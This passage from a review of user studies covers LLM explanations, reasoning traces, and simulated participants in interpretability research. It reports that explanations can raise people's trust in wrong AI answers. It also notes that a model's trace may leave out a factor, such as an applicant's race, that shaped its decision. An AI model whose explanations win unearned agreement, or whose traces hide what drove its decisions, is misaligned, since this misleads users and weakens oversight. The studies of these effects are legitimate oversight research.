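A formula for apartment prices is the same for every apartment, but a language model can write a new justification for each prediction, including the wrong ones. Bansal and colleagues studied this kind of explanation before such models were common. Their paper, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), used reviews and questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. To measure what explanations added, they compared them with a plain recommendation and a confidence score. Experts wrote the LSAT explanations because a program could not yet do it well. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports that, in Bansal's study, explanations made people agree with the AI more often whether it was right or wrong. It cites a similar result for language models from Kim and colleagues (2025), who also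 found that people relied less on wrong answers when they saw sources or when the explanation was inconsistent.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment that tested whether the wording of an explanation mattered. The 320 participants predicted either whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. A quarter saw only the prediction, and the others also read a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation of it.

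The explanations had no significant effect on accuracy (p = 0.44) but did affect how often people followed the model (p = 0.03). People followed it significantly more often with the neutral explanation than with the prediction alone. The most persuasive text slowed people's decisions and did not make them follow the model more often than the neutral one did, perhaps because they found its exaggerated language suspicious. In an unplanned analysis, much of the extra agreement came from cases in which the model was wrong.

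More agreement can still be worthwhile if the AI is usually right. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, collected 3,855 diagnostic decisions from 257 medical students. Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points in the 73% of cases the AI got right and lowered it by 4.9 points in the 27% it got wrong. The average effect was therefore

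0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9 = 4.6 − 1.3 = 3.3 points,

an improvement. If the two effects stayed the same, explanations would help on average with any AI that was right more than about 44% of the time. They would do more harm than good only if an error on a case the AI got wrong cost about three and a half times as much as an error on a case it got right. That could happen in medicine, where the AI may miss the rare disease a doctor most needs to find. The public in Xu and colleagues' study of skin photographs also lost more accuracy to the AI's mistakes when they read a written explanation.

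### Puzzles and law questions

Telling people how uncertain the model is might help them decide when to overrule it. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Persuasion Paradox*, compared this with written explanations. Their participants, university students in science and engineering, earned money for each correct answer.

In the first study, 27 students solved visual puzzles. Each puzzle was a grid of nine figures with one missing, and the students had to work out the pattern and choose the missing figure from eight options. They answered first alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and then after seeing an explanation, either a heatmap or a text by a language model. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer, then stayed about the same with the explanation (48.8%). Their confidence did not rise when they saw the answer, but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of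 5 when they saw the explanation (p = 0.010).

In the second study, 100 other students solved ten harder puzzles, of which the AI got six right and four wrong. One group worked alone, another saw only the AI's answer, and the other three saw the answer plus one addition each: a written explanation, a heatmap or the probability the model gave to each option. In a third study, 80 students answered ten LSAT questions, and the AI again got six right. The table compares the written explanations with the probabilities. Error recovery is how often students chose the right answer when the AI was wrong.

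| | Written explanation | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles: all answers correct | 57.0% | 60.5% |
| Puzzles: error recovery | 16.2% | 37.5% |
| Law questions: all answers correct | 72.5% | 47.0% |
| Law questions: error recovery | 47.5% | 35.0% |

The difference in error recovery on the puzzles looks large, at 13 corrected mistakes out of 80 against 30 out of 80, but each group had only 20 students with four wrong predictions each. The first version of the paper gives p < 0.001 for the differences in recovery between the groups, but the test result is identical to the one for overall accuracy, so the researchers probably copied it by mistake. The revised version, more cautiously titled *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gives p = 0.055 and calls the differences not significant. It also reports that none of the additions to the AI's answer significantly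 improved overall accuracy on the puzzles.

If the probabilities did help with the puzzles, this may be because they gave students a second guess. Students working alone solved only 24.6% of the puzzles, so most of them could not have worked out the right answer themselves when the model was wrong. But the model often spread its probability over several options, and a student who doubted the most likely one could choose the second most likely. On the law questions, the model was often almost certain even when wrong, so its probabilities gave little warning.

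The written explanations did much better on the law questions. Students who read them answered 72.5% correctly, compared with 48.5% with only the AI's answer and 55.5% with explanations by LSAT experts. The differences in overall accuracy were significant (p < 0.001). For recovery, the first version again repeats the accuracy test result, so it is less clear whether the explanations helped students catch mistakes or mainly helped them recognise right answers.

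Cohen and colleagues suggest that students can compare a law question directly with its explanation because both are in words, whereas they have to translate a description of a puzzle back into shapes. But the two studies also used different models and explanations, so they can't show that this caused the difference in results. In the first version of the paper, the researchers conclude that ratings of trust and clarity are poor guides to performance. Their own ratings don't fit that conclusion well, because students gave the highest ratings for understanding and trust to the help that produced the most correct answers, which was the probabilities on the puzzles and the written explanations on the law questions.

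### Finding the wrong step

If people can compare an explanation with the problem, the explanation's layout may affect how easily they find a mistake. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested this by asking 125 people to check worked solutions to school mathematics problems. Each person checked ten solutions, most of which contained an error the researchers had chosen in advance, and had to identify the wrong step.

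People found 73.5% of the errors when the solution was ordinary text, 80.6% when they could go through it one step at a time with the important numbers in colour, and 85.6% when it was a diagram with arrows between the quantities. They were also fastest with the diagram, averaging 57.9 seconds compared with 64.7 for text. Because 450 of the 500 solutions contained an error, the experiment provides much less evidence about how often people would object to a correct solution.

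Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, did measure such false alarms. They asked OpenAI's GPT-5 to solve arithmetic, factual and logic problems in six formats. These included step-by-step reasoning; Plan-and-Solve, in which the model wrote a plan and then carried it out; and Least-to-Most, in which it divided the problem into smaller ones and solved them in order. The 50 participants, recruited in university classes, looked for errors in solutions, some of which were correct and some of which contained a mistake the researchers had planted. They also said which format they preferred.

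| Format | Preferred by | False alarms on correct solutions | Found the planted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Plan-and-Solve | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Least-to-Most | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |

Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer formats that make them worse at checking, but the evidence is thin. The preference was 26% against 22%, or 13 people against 11. Each participant judged only one problem in each format, and the false-alarm rates were about 2 in 26 for step-by-step solutions, 5 in 26 for plans and 5 in 24 for smaller problems. A difference of three false alarms could easily be chance. The difference between step-by-step solutions and plans in finding the planted error is harder to dismiss, but people found errors almost as well with smaller problems as with step-by-step solutions.

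People also rated the step-by-step format highest for ease of understanding and for how far they would rely on it. When asked which format was best for detecting errors, 16 of 50 chose it, more than chose any other. Their opinions were therefore more accurate when they were asked about the particular task than when they were asked which format they liked overall.

Zhou and colleagues kept the reasoning the same and changed the layout, while Lim and colleagues asked the model for a different kind of solution each time, so their results on more elaborate presentations need not conflict. A diagram can help people follow a calculation, but a separate plan gives them more text to check before they reach the calculation.

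### When people can't check the answer

Many people ask a language model for help with problems they can't solve. Palod and colleagues imitated this situation with physics, chemistry and mathematics problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. Their participants were high school graduates who knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each saw eight answers from the language model DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong, and judged whether each was correct.

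DeepSeek R1 writes a long text, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. One group of 25 people saw this trace, a second saw a summary of it, a third read an argument that a model wrote afterwards to support the answer, a fourth read arguments on both sides, and a fifth saw only the answer. The final column of the table subtracts the wrong answers people accepted from the right answers they accepted, so a higher figure means they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

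| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who read the full trace accepted many more right answers than people who saw only the answer, but no more wrong ones. They told the two apart as well as people who read arguments on both sides. These results don't support the researchers' conclusion that only the arguments on both sides helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, and that traces increased acceptance of both. "False trust", which the researchers define as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, was highest when people saw only the answer (47.3%) and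 lower with the trace (41.9%), although they write that traces increased it.

Showing people both sides of the argument may still be the better choice when accepting a wrong answer is especially harmful, because people who read both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers. However, the 7.3-point difference between them and people who saw no explanation has a margin of error of about 14 points, even if every judgment is treated as independent. A larger experiment would have to confirm the difference.

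In 83.0% of cases, people judged the one-sided argument helpful for understanding how DeepSeek R1 had reached its answer, compared with only 56.5% for the full trace. But a different model wrote the argument after seeing the answer, so the argument could not have been a record of how R1 reached that answer.

### Overload, persuasion and checking

Overload explains only some of these results. It fits the poor performance with the open eight-feature model, and it may be why diagrams made errors easier to find. But overload should also make a long trace less useful than its summary, and Palod's participants did at least as well with the full trace. In Marusich's experiment, the explanations didn't improve people's decisions even though they were short.

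Persuasion could explain the many cases in which explanations led people to follow the AI more often, whether or not it was right. The effect doesn't seem to depend on persuasive language, since neutral explanations had at least as much effect as exaggerated ones in Marusich's experiment. Being given a reason may be enough, as it was for some people who received placebo explanations in earlier studies.

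Another possibility, which Lim and colleagues take from Fok and Weld (2024), is that an explanation helps only when the reader can use it to verify the answer. This accounts for more of the pattern. A reader can check the steps of a calculation or compare an argument with the text of a law question, but she can't check a prediction that a student will fail, because the student's absences and family background only make failure more or less likely. An explanation of such a prediction can give her reasons to agree but no way to discover that it is wrong.

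The three-bathroom apartment was a different kind of problem. People could have checked every step of the open two-feature model and found each one correct, because the mistake came from leaving out the number of bedrooms. To notice it, they had to look at the apartment as well as the explanation. A warning about the unusual layout led them to do that, and an argument against the answer might do the same in other cases. Similarly, the loan officer won't learn about the inherited house by reading the bank's formula more carefully, but she might if her form included a question about anything unusual in the applicant's circumstances.

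### Reasoning written for the model or for the reader

A model produces a reasoning trace on the way to its answer, so the trace seems to offer more than a formula or a justification. But developers use traces mainly to get better answers, and a text that improves a model's answers may not suit a reader. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) compared the two uses. The researchers trained four smaller language models to answer questions about which events happened at the same time. The training examples contained either DeepSeek R1's traces, summaries of those traces, explanations written afterwards, or short traces in which an algorithm had picked out the relevant facts.

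Three of the four models were most accurate after training on R1's original traces. The researchers then showed each of 100 people five examples of one kind of text. People rated their understanding of the reasoning at 3.46 out of 5 for the original traces and about 4.5 for the summaries and the algorithm's traces. They also found the original traces about twice as mentally demanding as the algorithm's (4.65 against 2.31). The algorithm's traces were among the worst for training, although people rated them the clearest.

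These are ratings, and nobody tested whether people understood the clearer texts better. The results also don't show that readability makes a trace less useful to a model, because R1's traces were much longer, which may have helped the models and tired the readers. Palod and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show summaries instead of the original traces, so commercial users mostly avoid the hard-to-read text. But the summaries are easier to read partly because they omit some of what the model wrote.

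Even a clear trace may give a false impression of how the model works. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) trained models on traces unrelated to the problems they accompanied, and these models performed about as well as models trained on correct traces. If unrelated text can be about as useful in training, then better answers from a model trained on traces are not evidence that it relies on what the text means to a reader.

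In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) asked people which earlier step in a model's reasoning text had influenced a later one, and used counterfactual measurements of the model to determine the right answer. People chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On questions where most people agreed, the majority's answer was right only 42% of the time, so readers often shared the same wrong idea of how the model had used the text.

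A person can find an error in a worked solution whether or not the model used that solution to reach its answer. If a line says that 7 × 8 is 54, the line is wrong either way. But suppose a loan officer wants to know whether an applicant's race counted against him in a language model's decision. She may read a trace that mentions only his income and savings, check both figures and find nothing wrong. She still wouldn't know, because the model could have used his race without writing it down.

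## Can formulas or simulated users replace human participants?

All the experiments described so far needed people, who cost money and take time. *CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) paid 335 people £9 each, about £3,000 in total, to predict the outputs of three models. A designer with dozens of possible explanations could hardly afford to test them all this way.

A substitute for human participants is even more necessary when a program builds the models, because it compares candidates while it searches. In *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020) used a program that produced 1,000 candidate formulas in each of 100 rounds. If ten people had each spent a minute on every candidate, a single run would have taken more than 16,000 person-hours.

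Researchers have tried to replace participants with formulas that score a model's form, language models that act as judges or participants, and programs that imitate how a person reads an explanation. To replace participants, a substitute must predict human scores for explanations and readers that its makers didn't use to build it, because a designer learns nothing new from one that only reproduces the answers it was fitted to.

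### Counting parts

The simplest formulas count a model's rules, conditions or features. Experiments with people support using these counts narrowly, to compare models that have the same format and that readers have to work through in full. The model with more parts will probably take longer to use. The parts need different weights, since one new chunk slowed readers in Lage and colleagues' study about as much as five or six lines did. COGAM gives weights of this kind to the curves on a chart.

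Virgolin and colleagues estimated the weights from people's answers. They generated 1,000 mathematical formulas and wrote questions about them. Some questions asked for a formula's output, and others asked how the formula behaved when one variable changed. In about 35 days, 334 people answered eight questions each and rated their confidence. The researchers multiplied the share of correct answers by the average confidence, then looked for properties of the formulas that predicted the result. They arrived at

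predicted score = 79.1 − 0.2 × parts − 0.5 × operations − 3.4 × special operations − 4.5 × nested special operations.

A formula's parts are its variables, constants and operations. Special operations go beyond ordinary arithmetic, such as sines and square roots. Adding "+ 3" to a formula adds two parts and one operation, which lowers the score by 0.9. Adding a sine adds only one part but lowers the score by 4.1, or by 8.6 if the sine is directly inside another special operation. A program that only counted parts would rate the sine as the simpler addition.

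To check the weights, Virgolin and colleagues sorted the answers into 73 groups of similar formulas and predicted each group from the other 72. The predictions accounted for about half of the variation between groups. This tests the weights on new formulas but not on new readers, because the same people's answers were spread across the groups. Many of them were students, academics, or members of an online forum about mathematics.

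The researchers then used the score to guide their program. At the same trade-off between accuracy and simplicity, it found formulas that were as accurate as those found by counting parts, or significantly more so. The researchers also considered the new formulas "arguably more interpretable". But a program that searches for high scores will tend to find formulas whose scores are too high, so a designer should test those formulas on people even if the weights worked well in the survey.

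No formula of this kind can measure whether a model makes sense. The bank's formula in the loan example has 19 parts, nine of them ordinary operations, so its predicted score is 79.1 − 3.8 − 4.5 = 70.8. If the bank replaced the applicant's age with her house number, the score would still be 70.8. Readers might apply the new formula just as accurately, but few would accept it. Counts of parts and operations also don't account for the preference for longer rules about mushrooms, and they can't predict whether someone will notice that a model has left out an important fact.

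### Language models as judges

A language model can at least respond to what an explanation means. In a 2025 study, Ai and colleagues used language models to write and rate explanations, then tested whether people learned from them.

The explanations taught people to find a fault in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. A good test rules out about half of the suspects whatever its result. If eight parts might be faulty, a test that splits them evenly always leaves four, while one that separates a single part from the rest will usually leave seven. A rule-learning program worked out this strategy from example circuits. Language models specialised in computer code described the program's rules in plain English, and another model condensed the descriptions into an explanation. Three judges (DeepSeek R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini) scored the explanations for qualities such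 as helpfulness, accuracy, depth and level of detail.

The researchers also used this method to explain the Island Game and sorting fruit by weight, which they had taught with hand-written templates in earlier experiments. In both cases, the judges rated the new explanations significantly higher than the templates. The judges were less reliable at spotting mistakes. When the researchers read the top-scoring quarter of the circuit explanations, they found that some ignored the circuit's structure. They therefore chose the explanations for the trial themselves, putting correctness before the judges' scores.

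The study recruited 150 people through Prolific and excluded six who were unusually slow. Of the other 144, 40 learned without explanations, 62 read the language models' explanations and 42 read short texts by experts. Everyone practised with feedback and then chose which test to run first in each of 15 problems, five each about circuits, blocked water pipes and finding a number in an ordered list. The same strategy works for all three. Each choice earned a score based on how much the test would reveal.

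The three groups' scores did not differ significantly for circuits (p = 0.32), pipes (p = 0.85) or lists (p = 0.41). But with groups of 40 and 62, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if Cohen's d was at least about 0.57, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

The researchers then split participants at the median score on the first problem. Among the 56 higher scorers, those given the experts' texts did better on circuits than those given no explanations (d = 1.08, p = 0.046) and those given the language models' explanations (d = 0.97, p = 0.038). Those given the language models' explanations did not do significantly better than those given none (p = 0.75). Ai and colleagues suggest that the experts' texts helped because they were brief and kept to the main rule, whereas the judges did not penalise complexity.

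That may be right, but these groups had only about 19 people each, and the analysis was exploratory. After a further split by reading time, the experts' texts had an advantage on lists among good starters who read slowly, but on the harder pipe problems among good starters who read quickly. Brevity alone doesn't explain both results, and with this many subgroups some will differ by chance.

Ai and colleagues conclude that the judges' ratings don't predict what people learn. The trial supports a weaker conclusion, that people may learn nothing measurable from an explanation the judges rated highly. It didn't include the templates the judges had rated poorly, and the judges had used the experts' texts as reference answers when scoring. To test whether judges rank explanations in the wrong order, researchers would need judges to rate the same explanations that people learn from. The judges were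 also models from early 2025, and later ones may do better.

### Language models as participants

Researchers can also give a language model the participants' task and record its answers. *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) gave seven language models the task from a study of counterfactual and causal explanations. Their answers supported most of the study's original conclusions, but some models' answers matched people's more closely than others did.

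In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) tested 14 models on adapted versions of five studies. They compared each model's ranking of the explanations with the ranking found in people, using a rank correlation that is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse.

| What the study was about | What the models ranked | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict a decision | 3 conditions, one without explanations | 0.71 |
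| Using an AI's advice about people's incomes | 3 conditions, one without advice | 0.67 |
| Wanting to see a recommended film | 6 conditions, one without explanations | 0.76 |
| Improving a model that predicts diabetes | 3 sets of explanations | 0.57 |
| Being willing to follow advice after a loan refusal | 200 plans | 0.51 |

The average over all five was 0.65. This is encouraging, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because three conditions have only six possible orders. A random ranking would match the human one exactly a sixth of the time and correlate with it positively half the time. The loan figure measures whether the models, like people in the original study, were less willing to follow plans that required larger changes. It doesn't compare the models' ratings with people's.

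The first study in the table was adapted from Warren and colleagues' experiment with the alcohol app. For eight of the 14 models, scores were highest with counterfactuals, lower with causal explanations and lowest with no explanation, the same order as the human scores. Two or three models would match by chance. But people had not done significantly better with counterfactuals than with causal explanations, so another group of people might not produce the same order. Kenny and colleagues also replaced alcohol and body weight with unnamed quantities, because the standard formula for blood alcohol was probably in the models' training data. This was sensible, but it removed the everyday knowledge that Warren's participants could use.

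A highly capable model can be a poor stand-in for a lay user. In another version of the study on advice, models had to identify people's professions from short biographies. They did so well without help that explanations could hardly improve their scores, and Kenny and colleagues left this version out of their main results. The newer and larger models also did not agree best with people overall. GPT-5 mini had the highest average correlation, at 0.88, compared with 0.71 for GPT-5.5.

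Kenny and colleagues also work out when a model will rank two explanations correctly despite getting the scores wrong. If h is the average human score for an explanation and e is the model's error, the order is certain to be right when

|e₁ − e₂| < |h₁ − h₂|.

Suppose people score 70% with one explanation and 64% with another. A model that overestimates the first score by 15 points and the second by 12 predicts 85% and 76%, which is the right order. If it instead overestimates them by 10 and 18 points, it predicts 80% and 82%. This reverses the order because the model's errors differ by 8 points, while the human scores differ by only 6.

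Small differences are therefore the easiest to get wrong. In 26 comparisons from four of the five studies (all but the one on loans), more of the models tended to match the human order when the human scores were further apart. But a substitute would save the most money when the difference is small. Detecting a difference of 9 points might take two groups of 430 people, while a small pilot would reveal a very large one. Taking more answers from the model doesn't help, because they only give a better estimate of the model's own ranking, which may not match the human one. Kenny and colleagues could recover most of a model's ranking with about 100 sets of answers.

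Simulated participants may also show effects that people don't. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) discusses an attempt by Cui and colleagues to repeat 156 psychology and management experiments with language models as the participants. The models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. This is a serious problem for research on explanations, where many experiments have found no significant benefit.

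Simulated participants also differed from people in two other studies. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) made small wording changes that greatly changed a question's meaning. The models' answers then differed noticeably from people's, even those of CENTAUR, a model trained on the results of psychology experiments. In Gröner and Chiou (2026), *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, GPT-4o did not accurately simulate the choices of 30 people. Neither study tested explanations, but both are reasons to check a model against people in each new use, as Schröder and colleagues recommend.

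Simulated participants never get tired, which is a defect in a study of comprehension, although some researchers count it as an advantage because it allows longer questionnaires. People find longer explanations harder partly because their attention and memory are limited, so a simulated reader without those limits will predict human comprehension least accurately for the longest explanations.

### Simulating a reader's memory

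CoAX, a program that imitates how a lay user predicts a model's output from a feature attribution, explicitly includes such limits. To design it, Bin Rawshan and colleagues asked 20 students to think aloud while they predicted, for example, whether a model would rate a wine as high or low quality. Coloured bars showed how strongly each feature pushed the model towards either answer.

The program then works as follows:

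1. It stores each practice case in a simulated memory, with the features, the explanation and the model's answer.
2. When it gets a new case with an attribution, it adds up the bars. Those for one answer count as positive and those for the other as negative.
3. It turns the total into a probability of choosing the first answer, 1 / (1 + e^(−s × total)), where s is the reader's sensitivity to the bars.
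4. When the explanation is hidden, it looks for remembered cases with similar values and uses them to estimate which way each feature points. It weights these estimates by the features' importance and adds them up.

Suppose that alcohol contributes +0.6 towards high quality, sulphates −0.2 and acidity −0.1, for a total of +0.3. A simulated reader with a sensitivity of 3 would choose "high quality" 71% of the time, while one with a sensitivity of 1 would choose it 57% of the time. Varying the sensitivity lets the program imitate both careful and careless people.

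In the fourth step, the program weights each remembered case by its similarity to the new one and divides that weight by the square root of the time since it stored the case. An equally similar case four times as old therefore counts half as much. Below a certain strength, the program treats the case as forgotten. It can also imitate people who ignore the explanation and watch only the few features that seemed to matter in earlier cases. When the attributions were hidden, this strategy fitted many participants better than adding up remembered bars.

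Bin Rawshan and colleagues fitted CoAX to the answers of 335 paid participants, who worked with data on wine, income or forests. Another 165 people had failed a screening test. Some participants saw attributions, some saw importance bars that didn't show a direction, and others saw no explanation. In each of two sessions, participants practised on ten cases, then predicted the model's output for 18 cases with their explanation, if they had one, and 18 without it. For each set of 18 answers, the researchers tried every strategy, adjusted its settings to match the answers and kept the strategy that fit best. Random guessing was the best fit for 14.2% of participants.

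The table compares CoAX with three ordinary prediction programs: a decision tree, a small neural network and a program that copies the answer from similar cases. It shows the typical probability that each of the four gave to the answer a person chose, calculated from the paper's averages. A coin toss would give 50%. The last two columns show the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which adds a penalty for every adjustable setting. A lower BIC is better.

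| Participants saw | CoAX | Best alternative | CoAX, BIC | Best alternative, BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 63% | 56% | 26.0 | 26.7 |
| Importance of features | 68% | 55% | 25.8 | 27.0 |
| Feature attribution | 73% | 65% | 25.7 | 21.3 |

CoAX matched people's answers more closely in all three conditions, but once the penalty is included, its advantage is small in the first two and the neural network does better for attributions. The paper nevertheless prints CoAX's BIC in bold as the best.

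These figures also measure how well CoAX fits answers its makers already had. They chose each person's strategy and settings using the same 18 answers they then scored the program on, so they did not test it on new readers or new explanations. The alternatives learned from the ten practice cases, but the researchers also tuned the alternatives' settings to people's answers. Rawshan and colleagues likewise fitted their related model for rules and weights to each participant separately.

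CoAX can still suggest experiments. In one simulation about wine, Bin Rawshan and colleagues increased the number of features from one to nine. Simulated readers without explanations did worse as features were added, while those with attributions did better. The researchers call such results hypotheses and say they need testing with real users. If people with attributions did worse with nine features than with three, CoAX's account of how they read would need to change.

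### How to check a substitute

Suppose the bank wants a program that can score drafts of its refusal letter. The bank could write 60 letters that vary in form, length and the features they mention, and measure how well 600 applicants understand them. Before work on the program begins, the bank sets aside 20 letters and 200 applicants at random. The program's makers may use only results from the other 40 letters and 400 applicants. When the program is finished, they use it to predict each set-aside letter's average score among the set-aside applicants.

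Hullman and colleagues explain that the random choice lets the bank estimate how well the program will do on all letters of the kind it sampled, even if a language model has seen some of them before. The bank still can't assume that the program will work for a different kind of letter, or for loan officers.

Even a perfect program wouldn't match the results exactly, because the human scores contain chance variation. If each of the 200 applicants reads five letters, every letter has 50 readers. Suppose that the letters' true average scores have a standard deviation of 5 points and that chance adds an error of 3 points to each average. The highest correlation the bank could expect is then

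5 / √(5² + 3²) = 0.86.

A program that reached 0.80 would therefore do very well. It should also do better than a simple word count, since otherwise the bank could use the count. A small average error is not enough, because if most letters score between 60% and 70%, a program that predicts 65% for every letter will usually be within five points but can't help anyone choose between them.

Predicting most individual answers correctly is also not enough. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation in which a language model's labels were 90% accurate, yet the effect calculated from them was wrong by roughly 30%. This can happen when the errors depend on the factor under study. In a study of letter length, for example, they would if a simulated reader found long and short letters equally easy but human readers did not.

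A small human sample can correct such errors. Suppose that simulated readers answer 80% of 1,000 questions about a letter correctly. People answer 100 of those questions, chosen at random, and get 66% right, while the simulated readers got 78% right on the same 100. The corrected estimate is

80 − (78 − 66) = 68%.

This gives the right answer on average even if the simulated readers predict people's answers poorly, but the better they predict, the more they add to the human data. In an example from Hullman and colleagues, researchers added 100,000 simulated answers about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones. The combined data were no more informative than 11,275 human answers.

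For now, formulas and simulated users are more useful for deciding what to test with people than for replacing those tests. The bank could have a program score all its draft letters, then show people the five highest-scoring letters and a few lower-scoring ones. If people understood the lower-scoring letters just as well, the bank would know that the scores were no help in choosing between them.
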